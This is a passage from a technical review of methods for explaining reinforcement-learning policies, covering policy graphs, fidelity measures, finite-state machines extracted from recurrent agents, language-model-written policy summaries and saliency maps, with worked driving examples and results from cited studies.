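To predict future actions, a person finds the node for the current state and follows the edges. When nodes have several edges, they multiply the probabilities along each path. If $P$ is the table of all the edge probabilities and $b_0$ marks the starting node, $b_0 P^n$ gives the probability of being in each node after $n$ steps.

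Suppose that making item 3 leaves item 4 unused 20% of the time, and that APG Gen has separated the four rows of the table correctly. An agent that starts with nothing will make item 4 and then item 3. It then has an 80% chance of having to make item 4 again and a 20% chance of being able to make item 1 at once. This branch is real because the outcome of making item 3 is random. In the graph, it looks the same as a false branch, which arises from merging states with different futures. To tell them apart, a reader would have to check the original transitions for a feature that predicts which way the agent goes.

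### Tests on larger production tasks

Topin and Veloso tested APG Gen on random versions of the production task, which they call PrereqWorld. In the random domains, using an ingredient did not always consume it. For each data point, they generated 100 tasks and ran 1,000 evaluations on each, except when measuring the size of the graph.

Topin and Veloso first tested how well APG Gen could identify the features that mattered in a given state after seeing only some of the states. The tasks had 15 items and therefore 32,768 states. With transitions from 10% of the non-terminal states, the algorithm classified over 93% of features correctly as important or unimportant. With 80% of the states, it classified 98.7% correctly, in both deterministic and random domains. Since each state has 15 features, these rates mean about one mistake per state and one mistake in every five states, respectively.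 Topin and Veloso attribute the errors to the algorithm always splitting on the most important feature first, which may not produce the best final grouping.

These are good results for such small samples, but the percentage combines two kinds of error, missing relevant features and including irrelevant ones. If most features are irrelevant in a typical state, an algorithm could score well while missing a large share of the relevant ones. For someone checking an agent, a missed feature is probably worse than an unnecessary one.

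The second test used transitions from half of the non-terminal states to predict actions several steps ahead. The predictions were consistently correct in deterministic domains, but in two random domains they became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went. Topin and Veloso think the decline comes from using average transition probabilities for all the states in a node. An average may be nearly right for the next step, but the errors add up over several steps.

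The perfect result in deterministic domains is surprising, because the published algorithm with a threshold of 1 makes wrong predictions after a single step in the four-item task, which is also deterministic. Perhaps the program that Topin and Veloso ran measured importance as the full change from 0 to 1, as they describe in their text. Item 3 would then have an importance of 2, and the algorithm would split the group correctly.

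Topin and Veloso also measured how the graph grows with the task by varying the number of items, which gave tasks with between 32 and 1,073,741,824 states. Each additional item doubles the number of states, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. They conclude that the size of the graph depends more on how many actions the task takes than on how many states it has.

The four-item task shows how this is possible. Adding ten more useless items would multiply the number of states by 1,024 without adding a node to the graph. But the researchers also kept the tasks short by generating only those whose expected number of actions was within 10% of twice the number of items, so a task with 30 items and a billion states took about 60 actions. A car in traffic may meet far more situations that require different behavior, so its graph could be much larger.

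In this test, the sample contained half as many transitions as there were non-terminal states, or about 268 million for the largest task. The running time is proportional to the number of transitions, but that number doubled with every new item. Topin and Veloso did not test whether a much smaller sample would produce an equally good graph for the largest tasks.

All three tests used policies and values from value iteration, a method that repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values stop changing. Topin and Veloso developed APG Gen to explain agents that use neural networks, and it accepts values from any source. But if a network overestimates the value of some states, APG Gen may separate states that the agent treats alike or merge states that it treats differently. The tests don't show how often this would happen.

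### What the merging assumes

APG Gen works only for deterministic policies, because it begins by identifying the action the policy takes in each state. For policies that choose actions at random, Topin and Veloso suggest averaging the probability of each action over the states in a node, but they did not test this. The driving agents that Huang and colleagues used to find critical states would need this extension, because the agents earned a bonus for varying their actions.

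APG Gen also requires binary features, a restriction that Milani and colleagues suggest future methods should relax. Other features can be converted in standard ways. As Zien and colleagues note, a feature with several categories can become one binary feature per category, and an ordered quantity can become several binary features, each for whether it is below a certain limit. A car's speed, for example, might become two features, one for below 50 km/h and one for below 100 km/h. But if the car begins to behave differently at 80 km/h, APG Gen can't split the states there. The features affect only which distinctions the graph can make, not how the agent drives or values states.

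Considering one feature at a time can also hide differences that depend on two features together. Suppose a car is in the left or right lane, and there are roadworks ahead in the left or right lane. All four combinations are equally common, and in each the car drives straight on for the moment. The value is −9 if the roadworks are in the car's lane and −1 if they aren't. The average is −5 for a car in either lane, and also −5 for roadworks in either lane. Both features therefore have an importance of zero, so APG Gen never splits the group, although the car will soon have to change lanes in half of the states.

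Zien and colleagues designed the measure to work for any feature, including pairs of features. A user could add a feature for roadworks in the car's own lane, and its importance would be 4, but they would have to think of it in advance or include every possible pair. With 15 features there are 105 pairs, and the running time grows with the square of the number of features.

The assumption that equal value means equal treatment is harder to fix. The car from the earlier example loses 1 point for each second of delay and 4 points for each close merge. In one situation, the gap in front of the neighboring vehicle is blocked, so the car must wait four seconds and merge behind. In another, the gap is open and waiting would take six seconds, so the car will merge closely in front. The value is −4 in both situations, and in both the car first keeps its lane for another moment.

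Whether the gap is open determines what the car will do but doesn't affect the value, so its importance is zero and no threshold would separate the two situations. The graph would show a single node for keeping the lane, with one edge to waiting and one to cutting in. A passenger would want to know which to expect, but merging the two situations removes that information.

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bisimulation, a stricter standard that requires merged states to match in their rewards and in where each action leads, not only in their values. This would keep the two merging situations apart, but it generally produces more groups. Comparing values can also cause unnecessary splits. Two cars that drive the same route with the same actions belong in one node by Topin and Veloso's own condition, but if one has to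 pay a toll on the way, their values differ and APG Gen may separate them.

Topin and Veloso recognize that the value is a convenient substitute and that APG Gen could use another measure. A program could, for instance, simulate the next few actions from each state and merge only states where these actions match. This would distinguish waiting from cutting in, but it would require many more simulations.

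Their paper has no user study, but they were preparing one to compare ways of presenting the graph, and they expected non-experts to need a different format. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the evidence for the graph's interpretability was purely computational. A graph with few nodes can still be hard to understand, especially when the nodes have numbers instead of descriptions. In *CAPS*, McCalmone, Le and colleagues (2022) showed people such a graph for a simple task in which a car has to climb a hill. Only 3% of 39 answers identified the node that matched the car's current situation.

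## How faithful a small graph is to the policy

Most people in the CAPS study misread its graph, but even someone who reads a graph correctly will mispredict the agent if the graph is wrong about it. Fidelity is how closely a simplified description reproduces what the policy does. Researchers measure it in several ways, and a graph can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Actions, next steps and reward

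The simplest measure is how often the graph and the agent choose the same action. *ReShap* (2026), a method for turning game-playing policies into readable ones, uses this formula:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\right]$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the simplified policy, $\pi$ is the original and $S$ is the set of states tested.

Another measure is how well the graph predicts where the agent goes next. Topin and Veloso tested this by predicting actions several steps ahead. One can also calculate how probable the agent's real trajectories would be if the graph were correct. *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) used a likelihood-based test for graphs of game-playing agents.

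Finally, a program can let the graph act. In each state, it finds the matching node and takes that node's action. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, compare the total reward over $T$ steps:

$$\Delta R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t \;\middle|\; \hat{\pi}\right]$$

The four-item production task shows that these measures can give different results. With a threshold of 1, APG Gen's graph matches the agent's action in every state and earns the same reward, but still contains the false branch from making item 4 to making item 1.

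A graph can also agree with the agent on almost every decision and still perform badly when used to choose actions. Suppose a car makes 1,000 decisions, braking in the ten where a pedestrian is ahead and driving on in the rest, and a graph puts all 1,000 in a node for driving on. The graph agrees with the car 99% of the time. But in state B, braking was worth 5 and every other action −20 or less, so a car that followed the graph would lose at least 25 points at each pedestrian. Conversely, a graph that always prescribes overtaking on the left will often disagree with a car that overtakes on the right, but following it may earn just as much.

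| Graph | Same action as the agent | Predicted next steps | Reward when the graph acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-item task, threshold of 1 | always | a false 50% branch | same |
| Car, pedestrians merged with open road | 99% | mostly right | much lower |
| Car, overtakes on the other side | seldom when overtaking | wrong lane | about the same |

One remedy is to give more weight to disagreements that would lose more reward. According to Milani and colleagues, VIPER does something similar when it trains its decision trees, by favoring states in which the worst action would lose the most reward. This weighting would expose the error with the pedestrians, as long as the agent's own Q-values show that the choice matters.

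The false branch in the four-item task also means the graph is not really a Markov chain, because what follows item 4 depends on what the agent made before it. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives a four-state example in which a transition has a probability of 0.5 without the history and 1 with it. The agent in that example can repeat an action any number of times before the difference between the merged states shows, so a reader who remembered only the last few nodes could still be wrong.

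### Choosing what to merge on

APG Gen merges states that have the same action and similar values. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) instead grouped states by the features that an agent's neural network had learned, and described policies for three Atari games. States with similar features end up in the same group, so the groups reflect distinctions that the network makes. However, the groups have no labels and, as Milani and colleagues point out, a person has to inspect them to work out what the states in each group have in common.

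CAPS uses a decision tree to group states, describes the nodes in plain language and lets the user choose the size of the graph. A related 2023 method also uses a tree, to separate states where the agent acts differently. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that such a tree can produce labels like "sugar high" and "sugar low" with an arbitrary cutoff between them.

Users can also choose the graph's distinctions themselves, an approach that Hayes and Shah proposed in 2017 and Climent and colleagues adopted in 2021. The user writes a list of predicates, which are statements that are true or false in any state, such as "the agent is holding an onion". States in which the same predicates are true share a node. A program records how often each node occurs as the agent runs, which actions the agent takes there and where they lead. It doesn't need the agent's network, Q-values or reward. Unlike a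 node in APG Gen, each node can have several actions, each with its own probability.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested such graphs on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. They watched each agent for 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. The basic set of predicates described what the agent was holding, the state of the pots and the next move toward each object. Larger sets added what the other cook was holding, the other cook's direction, or both.

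To see how much each graph left uncertain, the researchers calculated the entropy of each node:

$$H(s) = -\sum_{s',a} P(s',a \mid s) \log_2 P(s',a \mid s)$$

This is the sum of the uncertainty about the agent's action and the uncertainty about where that action leads. More detailed predicates usually reduced the first but increased the second, because the agent could go to more nodes.

In one kitchen layout, the two cooks worked in separate areas and had to pass things over a counter. One cook was an agent trained to work with a partner that imitated people, and the pair scored 107.99 on average. The table shows the results when graphs of this agent replaced it.

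| Predicates | Action entropy (bits) | Total entropy (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.70 | 2.17 | 0 |
| Basic, plus what the partner holds | 1.57 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Basic, plus the partner's direction | 1.65 | 2.44 | 108.60 |
| All | 1.49 | 2.40 | 116.60 |

The graph that included what the partner was holding had lower entropy than the one that included the partner's direction, but it scored nothing. The largest graph scored higher than the agent it was supposed to describe. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues regard this as a warning sign, since a graph that outscores the agent may have captured a different policy.

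A small example shows why entropy can mislead. An agent at a traffic light can move in four directions. It gains reward for going up on green and loses reward for going up on red. Green appears only 5% of the time, and the agent always goes up when it does. On yellow it always goes left, and on red it moves at random in any direction but up. One graph has a node for green and another for red and yellow together. Its action entropy is 0.89, mostly because of the harmless random moves on red. A second graph has a node for red and another for green and yellow together, and its entropy is only 0.71. The lower entropy makes the second graph look better, but an agent that followed it would go up on green only about a tenth of the time.

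More detail also requires more data. The Overcooked graphs came from at most 600,000 steps each. Ten independent true-or-false predicates allow 1,024 nodes, or about 590 steps per node on average. Twenty predicates allow over a million nodes, so most would have no data. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add that the critical states most in need of explanation are often rare. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) treats choosing a state abstraction as a form of compression, in which a smaller description may reduce the reward an agent can earn with it.

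### Adding intentions to the graph

A policy graph can show that a cook will probably step right without showing what the step is for. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore let the user propose desires. A desire consists of a set of nodes $S_d$ and an action $a_d$ that would fulfill it there, such as handing over soup at the service counter. The agent's intention to fulfill desire $d$ from node $s$ is the probability that it will do so:

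$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,d)} P(p)\, P(a_d \mid \text{last node of } p)$$

The set $\mathcal{P}(s,d)$ contains every path from $s$ to a node where the agent could fulfill the desire $d$, except paths on which it has already done so. In one Overcooked state, the agent held a dish beside a finished pot of soup. The graph gave a 0.82 probability that it would deliver soup, and the most promising path was to fill the dish, step right, step down and deliver it.

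The user also sets a commitment threshold, the lowest probability that counts as an intention. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an intention 77% of the time, and the expected chance of fulfilling it was 91%. In another layout, agents that specialized in delivering soup had an intention only about 15% of the time because they appeared idle for long periods. A lower threshold would explain more of their behavior, but more of the explanations would be wrong.

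The 91% is calculated from the graph's own probabilities. If the graph merges states with different futures, the resulting error carries over to the intentions. A high figure therefore needs to be checked separately against what the agent does.

### Finite-state machines from recurrent policies

Some agents use a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Such an agent may act differently in two identical scenes because of what happened earlier, and a graph based only on the current scene would miss this. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, developed a way to include the memory:

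1. Run the trained agent and record its memory and the features its network extracts from the screen, both of which are long lists of numbers.
2. Train two small networks to compress these lists into short codes, in which every entry is −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the originals from the codes.
3. Insert the small networks into the agent, so that everything it remembers or sees passes through the codes. If it plays worse, train it further to match the original agent's action probabilities.
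4. Run the new agent and record each distinct memory code, its action, and which memory code follows after each observation. The result is a finite-state machine, a graph in which the next state depends on the current one and on what the agent sees.
5. Merge states and observations wherever this leaves the machine's behavior unchanged.

The table gives results for four Atari games, using the machine with the highest score where the scores differed.

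| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 |

The Bowling machine had only one observation, so its actions didn't depend on the screen. It played a fixed sequence of moves and then repeated a loop. Koul and colleagues note that this was not obvious from watching the agent play.

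In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The original agent did this, but the machine didn't, so it ran out of time. This situation is so rare that the machine could have matched the agent's action in almost every state and still lost nearly half the score. The loss came from the codes, which reconstructed rare parts of the game poorly. The small size of the final graph did not cause it, since the machine with 1,898 states also scored 423.

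A machine with few states can also be hard to understand. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), Danesh, Koul and colleagues found that the final merging step grouped scenes that looked quite different to people, because it preserved only the machine's logic. They kept the large machine and simplified the drawing instead, for example by replacing an unbranched chain of states with a single arrow. One Bowling machine had 630 states, but the next state depended on the screen in only five of them.

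Danesh and colleagues then removed branches one at a time, keeping each change if the score stayed within a set tolerance. They could remove every branch in all seven Atari games they tried. One Ms. Pac-Man machine went from 43 branching states to none and still scored 3,060 points. In Pong, the choice of branch had depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. The researchers compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes based on whether the temperature is odd or even.

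The pruned Ms. Pac-Man machine earns the same reward as the original agent, but it is a different policy because it no longer responds to the screen. Danesh and colleagues pruned the machines to find out whether such responses mattered, not to preserve the agent's behavior. The games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of moves could work every time. In LunarLander, where conditions vary, pruning only reduced one machine's branching states from 195 to 184. Someone who used a pruned graph to predict the original agent's actions could be badly wrong as soon as the game changed.

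### Graphs for teams of agents

Only 12 of the 49 papers in Milani and colleagues' survey included user studies. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026), one of the few later studies of graph summaries, covers teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The nodes in its graphs are tasks, labeled with the agents that completed them, and the edges show which tasks had to come first. Suppose robot 1 puts out a fire, robot 2 clears rubble, and they then rescue a victim together. The graph has edges from the fire and the rubble to the rescue, but none between the fire and the rubble, because neither robot's record shows which came first.

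Boggess and colleagues compared their graphs with a baseline adapted from CAPS, which drew a separate graph for each agent. For nine agents with seven search-and-rescue tasks, their own graphs averaged eight nodes, and the baseline had 534. But each of their graphs covered a single episode, while the baseline covered 100. All 100 episodes produced different graphs, so one small graph would show a reader the task order for only 1% of them.

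Twenty people answered six questions with each kind of summary, such as which robots were most likely to complete a task and whether one task always came before another. They got 4.25 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline, a significant difference ($p \le 0.01$). They rated the new summaries significantly higher for completeness, but not for the other six qualities, which included understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness. Boggess and colleagues think people may have been more familiar with the baseline's flowchart layout.

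The new summaries showed the three most frequent plans, each as a table of tasks and a list of rules about their order instead of a drawn graph, so the study can't separate the benefit of including teamwork from the benefit of the format. It does show a weakness of using a separate graph for each agent. Even if each agent's most likely sequence of tasks is correct, the team may be unlikely to carry out those sequences together.

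### When the graph describes a different policy

Milani and colleagues object that a simplified model is an explanation of that model, not of the original policy. This applies even when the two behave alike, because the agent does not choose its actions by following the graph. User studies can miss this difference. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning saw a decision tree and had to predict the tree's action in Ms. Pac-Man. A participant could answer every question correctly and still mispredict the original agent wherever its action differs from the tree's.

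One way to remove the gap between the readable model and the policy is to let the model choose the actions. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapts Koul and colleagues' method to extract a controller that a program can check against formal requirements. *AgensFlow* (2026), a system for coordinating several AI agents, learns a graph directly and uses it to choose actions. For each action, an operator can look up how often the system tried it, its average reward and how often it failed. But the agents that the system coordinates may still be opaque, and replacing a trained policy can greatly reduce performance, as the Breakout score shows.

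If the original policy keeps choosing the actions, the user can at least see where the graph is unreliable. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plotted an Overcooked agent's intentions during a run and marked the moments when it entered a state that was not in the graph. Near the end, the agent stood beside the service counter holding soup but never delivered it. It kept trying to interact with an onion on the counter in front of it and then turning away. This situation had not come up in any of the 1,500 episodes used to build the graph, so the graph could not have predicted the failure, but the researchers knew where to look because the state was marked as missing.

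A second study by Boggess and colleagues suggests that people can use information about uncertainty. In the study, 21 people read answers to questions about when robots would do a task, why the robots hadn't done it and what the robots would do next. The new answers distinguished conditions that must hold from those that may hold, while the baseline answers listed only those that must hold. People made significantly better predictions with the new answers for all three kinds of question, and the extra information did not slow them down. The new answers again described teamwork better, so the information about uncertainty may account for only part of the improvement.

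An overall agreement figure of 99% would be less useful to a driver than a warning on the node for pedestrians. Even a separate figure for each node covers only recorded situations. *StructRL* (2026), which builds graphs to help agents learn, distinguishes a graph that merges states with different futures from one that only lacks a transition nobody has observed. If a car's graph has no edge from keeping its lane to swerving, the car may never swerve, or nothing may have run in front of it during the recorded drives.

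## Summaries written in words

A driver who watches five clips of her car has to find the pattern in them herself. If the car brakes for a pedestrian in one clip and at a red light in another, she can only guess whether it would brake for a dog. A written summary can state the pattern, such as that the car brakes for anything in its path.

Admoni and colleagues describe this difference with two terms common in text summarization research. An extractive summary copies pieces of the original, as HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does with recorded play, while an abstractive summary makes new statements about it. A sentence can describe something the agent never does, and the reader can't tell this from the sentence alone. Clips avoid this problem because they always show something the agent did, although viewers can still draw the wrong conclusions from them.

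### Answers built from predicates

Robots could describe their policies in words well before large language models existed. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that answers questions such as "When do you do this?" and "Why didn't you do that?" Someone first writes a list of predicates, each with an English phrase. If a car is asked "When do you brake?", the program finds the states in which the car brakes and looks for a short logical combination of predicates that is true in those states and no others. It then puts the phrases for those predicates into a sentence.

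Suppose there are three predicates: the light is red ($R$), a pedestrian is ahead ($P$) and the road is wet ($W$). They can combine in eight ways, and the car brakes in the six that include a red light or a pedestrian. A full list of these six would be tedious to read, but logical minimization shortens it:

$$(R \land P \land W) \lor (R \land P \land \lnot W) \lor (R \land \lnot P \land W) \lor (R \land \lnot P \land \lnot W) \lor (\lnot R \land P \land W) \lor (\lnot R \land P \land \lnot W) = R \lor P$$

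For a self-driving car, the answer to "When do you brake?" might be "I brake when the light is red or a pedestrian is ahead." If the car failed to brake for pedestrians on wet roads, the answer would become "I brake when the light is red, or when a pedestrian is ahead and the road is dry." A driver without technical training could see that something is wrong with this car. Hayes and Shah present fault diagnosis by non-experts as one use of their system, which they demonstrated on hand-written controllers and on agents that had learned with tables or neural networks.

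The answer can only be as good as the predicates. Without a predicate for wet roads, the recordings would show the car braking for pedestrians only some of the time, and no expression could separate the two cases. Minimization can also produce claims that the recordings don't support. If they contain no pedestrians on wet roads, a program that is allowed to treat that case either way will produce the shorter sentence, which implies that the car brakes for them.

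### How SySLLM writes a summary

SySLLM, the method that described an agent's detours among moving obstacles, needs no list of predicates and can report patterns that nobody thought to ask about. For agents in small gridworlds, Admoni and colleagues used it as follows:

1. The agent plays 50 episodes.
2. At every step, a program called a captioner describes in words what the agent sees, such as a locked door in front of it and a key to its left. It also names the agent's action, such as "turn left".
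3. The program stores the captions in order, with the episode, the step and the reward so far.
4. It sends this log to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, with a description of the task. The prompt asks for recurring patterns, ways of handling obstacles, differences between episodes and figures such as the number of steps.
5. The language model writes ten summaries, $T_1$ to $T_{10}$. A second model turns each into a list of numbers, $\phi(T_i)$, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists.
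6. The program averages the ten lists and measures how far each summary is from the average:

$$c = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \phi(T_i), \qquad d_i = \lVert \phi(T_i) - c \rVert$$

It keeps the fifth-closest summary as a compromise between generality and detail. Admoni and colleagues found that summaries near the average tended to be general, while those further away contained more details about particular situations.

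This choice helps to avoid an unusual summary, but it doesn't test whether the summary is true. If eight of the ten summaries contain the same mistake, the one the program keeps will probably contain it too.

Logs from Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft, were too long for the language model to read at once, so it summarized each of five episodes and then combined the summaries. A behavior that occurs in one episode out of 50 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in five episodes, and even if it appears, the model may leave it out of the episode summary or the combined one.

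The method changed little between the first version of the paper and the one published in 2026. The later version generalizes the two rounds used for Crafter into a procedure that splits a log as often as necessary. It also gives the language model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, as 0.5 instead of 0.2. But each agent's scores in the expert evaluation are the same in both versions, so the researchers apparently did not repeat that evaluation with new summaries.

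### Comparing the summaries with experts' own

Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students with experience training agents. Three of them watched each agent for about two minutes and wrote their own summaries, following instructions similar to the language model's prompt. The researchers then broke all the summaries into separate points and calculated two scores.

Recall is the share of an expert's points that also appear in the SySLLM summary, with partial matches counting as half. If an expert made six points, of which four match fully and one partly, recall is $4.5/6 = 0.75$. Precision is the share of SySLLM's points that the experts accepted, so each expert also judged the points they had not made themselves.

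| Agent | Mean recall | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, wide view | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock a door, narrow view | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Avoid moving obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Cross a gap in lava | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Open a red door, then a blue one | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Find a way past walls | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, trained agent | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random actions | 0.902 | 0.929 |

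For the six gridworld agents, mean recall was 0.814 and mean precision was 0.819. Including the two Crafter agents raised these averages to 0.840 and 0.839, the figures given in the later version. The summary that mentioned detours among moving obstacles had the lowest precision.

These are good scores for a language model with no special training for the task, but the experts were an imperfect standard. They had seen only two minutes of play, while the language model was given 50 episodes, so an expert could reject a true statement about something they had not seen or accept a false one because it sounded plausible. The experts also noticed different things, so recall for the wide-view agent was 0.5 against one expert's summary and 0.917 against another's.

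### Patterns that aren't there

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that its source material does not support. All three experts rejected one such statement, that the agent finding its way past walls "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The captions describe whatever is near the agent, so they probably mention walls often. The language model may have mistaken these mentions for something the agent was doing.

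The full summary of the wide-view agent, which Admoni and colleagues give as an example, contains other errors. It refers to 70 episodes, although the log had 50, possibly because the prompt mentions a limit of 70 steps per episode. It also attributes a limited range of vision to the agent and suggests expanding it, although this agent saw a window of 7 × 7 squares and the short-sighted agent saw only 3 × 3. The summaries describe both agents as heavily influenced by their immediate field of vision. The prompt may have contributed to the emphasis on limited vision, because it included an instruction to work out the agent's field of vision and a statement that the agent might see only part of the grid.

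The wide-view agent failed to open the door in 7% of 500 test episodes, but the same summary reports no evidence that it ever got stuck. At that rate, a log of 50 episodes would contain three or four failures on average, and the chance of none would be under 3%. The summary gives the typical length of successful episodes but doesn't describe any failures. The short-sighted agent failed 23% of the time and took more than twice as many steps on average, but one of the main points in its summary is that it finds keys and doors efficiently. A supervisor deciding where to watch these agents would learn little from these summaries.

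On the other hand, when agents acted at random, the language model described their behavior as unstructured and full of repeated, useless actions instead of inventing a strategy for them. This is a useful check, because any strategy it reported would have been false. GPT-4 Turbo is also far behind current language models, which would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

However, a better language model could not make up for a poor captioner. If the captioner calls both trucks and small cars "vehicles", a car that leaves more room for trucks will seem to drive inconsistently. Admoni and colleagues wrote rules for their captioners, which is fairly easy in a simulator that provides the position of every object. For a real car, a vision system would have to write the captions, and its mistakes would appear in the log.

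### Why people preferred the text

Admoni and colleagues also compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in a study of 192 people. The three agents, which had to unlock a door, were the wide-view agent, the short-sighted one and one that acted at random. Each participant watched two minutes of complete episodes of one agent, then rated a written summary and a highlight video of that agent on eight qualities, including clarity, accuracy and usefulness. Participants rated the written summary higher on all eight, and 75.5% preferred it for understanding the agent's overall behavior.

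A second task tested whether people could recognize an agent from its summary. Each participant received either three written summaries or three highlight videos and, for each one, picked the matching agent from three 20-second clips. Both groups did better than chance, and the differences in accuracy between them were not significant for any agent ($p = 0.31$, $0.41$ and $0.39$). The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so neither format was consistently ahead. For the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were significantly more confident than those who had watched the videos ($p = 0.0008$).

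The study therefore shows that people liked the written summaries more, but not that they understood the agents better. It also doesn't show that the formats were equally good, since a real difference could have gone undetected. Recognition is a fairly easy test because someone can pick out an agent that acts at random without knowing what either of the others would do in a new situation.

The order of the first task may have favored the text. People had already watched two minutes of the agent when they saw the summaries, so the highlight video showed them more of the same, while the text offered an interpretation. Several participants said they liked having one. One wrote that the agent sometimes seemed to turn at random and that the summary explained why. But the language model was given only captions of the agent's behavior and had no access to its neural network, so any reason it gave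 was a guess. Another participant believed they had learned about the "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. The agent had no such code, because its behavior came from a trained network.

Admoni's overview of her doctoral research, *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (2026), warns that fluent explanations can give people a false sense of understanding. She adds that the more abstract and fluent a summary is, the harder it is to assess whether it reflects what the agent does. People's ratings can also miss a real benefit. In the study of robot teams by Boggess and colleagues, people's answers improved, but their ratings barely reflected the improvement.

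### Testing the words against behavior

Writing a description of a policy before creating the policy avoids having to guess at it from its behavior. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) lets people without technical training teach a simulated racing car through instructions and demonstrations. A language model turns the instructions into an English description of how the car should make decisions, then writes a program that follows it. The demonstrations set the program's weights, which determine how strongly each feature affects steering, gas and brakes. The user can read the description as a summary of the car's strategy.

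This summary describes the policy's structure, as long as the language model has translated it into code correctly. But it leaves out most of what the car learns from the demonstrations. The summary might state that the car steers according to its position in the lane and the direction of the road ahead. If training reduces the weight on the road's direction almost to zero, the car barely reacts to upcoming bends, but the summary stays the same. Zhu and colleagues tested the method with 34 people and found that it produced more robust driving than ordinary imitation learning. That comparison did not measure whether people could predict the cars' behavior from the summary.

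*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) converts written explanations of existing policies into explicit rules that a program can evaluate and improve. Like earlier methods, the system uses predicates, but it can also extend and refine them. A language model interprets the user's questions. Terra and colleagues evaluate the explanations by how well they represent the recorded data and the task.

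A simple test of this kind could check the rule that a car brakes when the light is red or a pedestrian is ahead. Suppose the condition holds in 200 recorded states and the car brakes in 180 of them, so the rule is right 90% of the time. If the car brakes in 240 states altogether, the rule accounts for 75% of its braking. The program can also list the 20 states in which the car should have braked but didn't, which a driver would most want to see. Unlike the experts in the SySLLM study, the program can check every recorded state.

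Many of the statements in SySLLM's summaries would be hard to test this way. Before a program could check whether an agent makes unnecessary turns among closely spaced obstacles, someone would have to define "closely spaced" and "unnecessary". Admoni and colleagues propose pairing each pattern in a summary with clips that illustrate it, which would at least let readers see what the words refer to. But clips chosen to fit a statement can't reveal its exceptions, so a reader who wants to know whether the car always brakes for pedestrians also needs a search for times it didn't.

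## Adding saliency maps to policy summaries

A clip may show a driver her car braking as a pedestrian steps off the curb. If the traffic light is also red, she can't tell whether the car reacted to the light or the pedestrian. A saliency map, an image overlay marking the parts of the input that most influenced a decision, might help. If it highlighted the light and not the pedestrian, she would have reason to worry that the car might not brake for a pedestrian when the light is green.

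A saliency map shows what an agent relied on for only one decision, while a policy summary covers many decisions but leaves this information out. Huber and colleagues therefore added saliency maps to clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that selects important but varied states. They believe their 2021 experiment was the first user study of this combination for reinforcement learning agents.

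### How to find the influential pixels

One approach is to alter part of the image and see how the network's output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small circle of the screen and score it by the size of the change:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the original screen, $I'$ is the blurred one, and $\pi(I)$ is the list of the network's outputs for all actions. Repeating this calculation across the screen produces the map.

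*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to image classifiers and Atari agents. LRP works backward through the network without altering the image. It starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below that, until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same in every layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the Q-value.

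Versions of LRP differ in how they divide the relevance. Suppose neuron $k$ has relevance $R_k$, and neuron $j$ in the layer below has activation $a_j$ and is connected to $k$ with weight $w_{jk}$. The $z^+$ rule ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance in proportion to the positive ones:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^+}\, R_k$$

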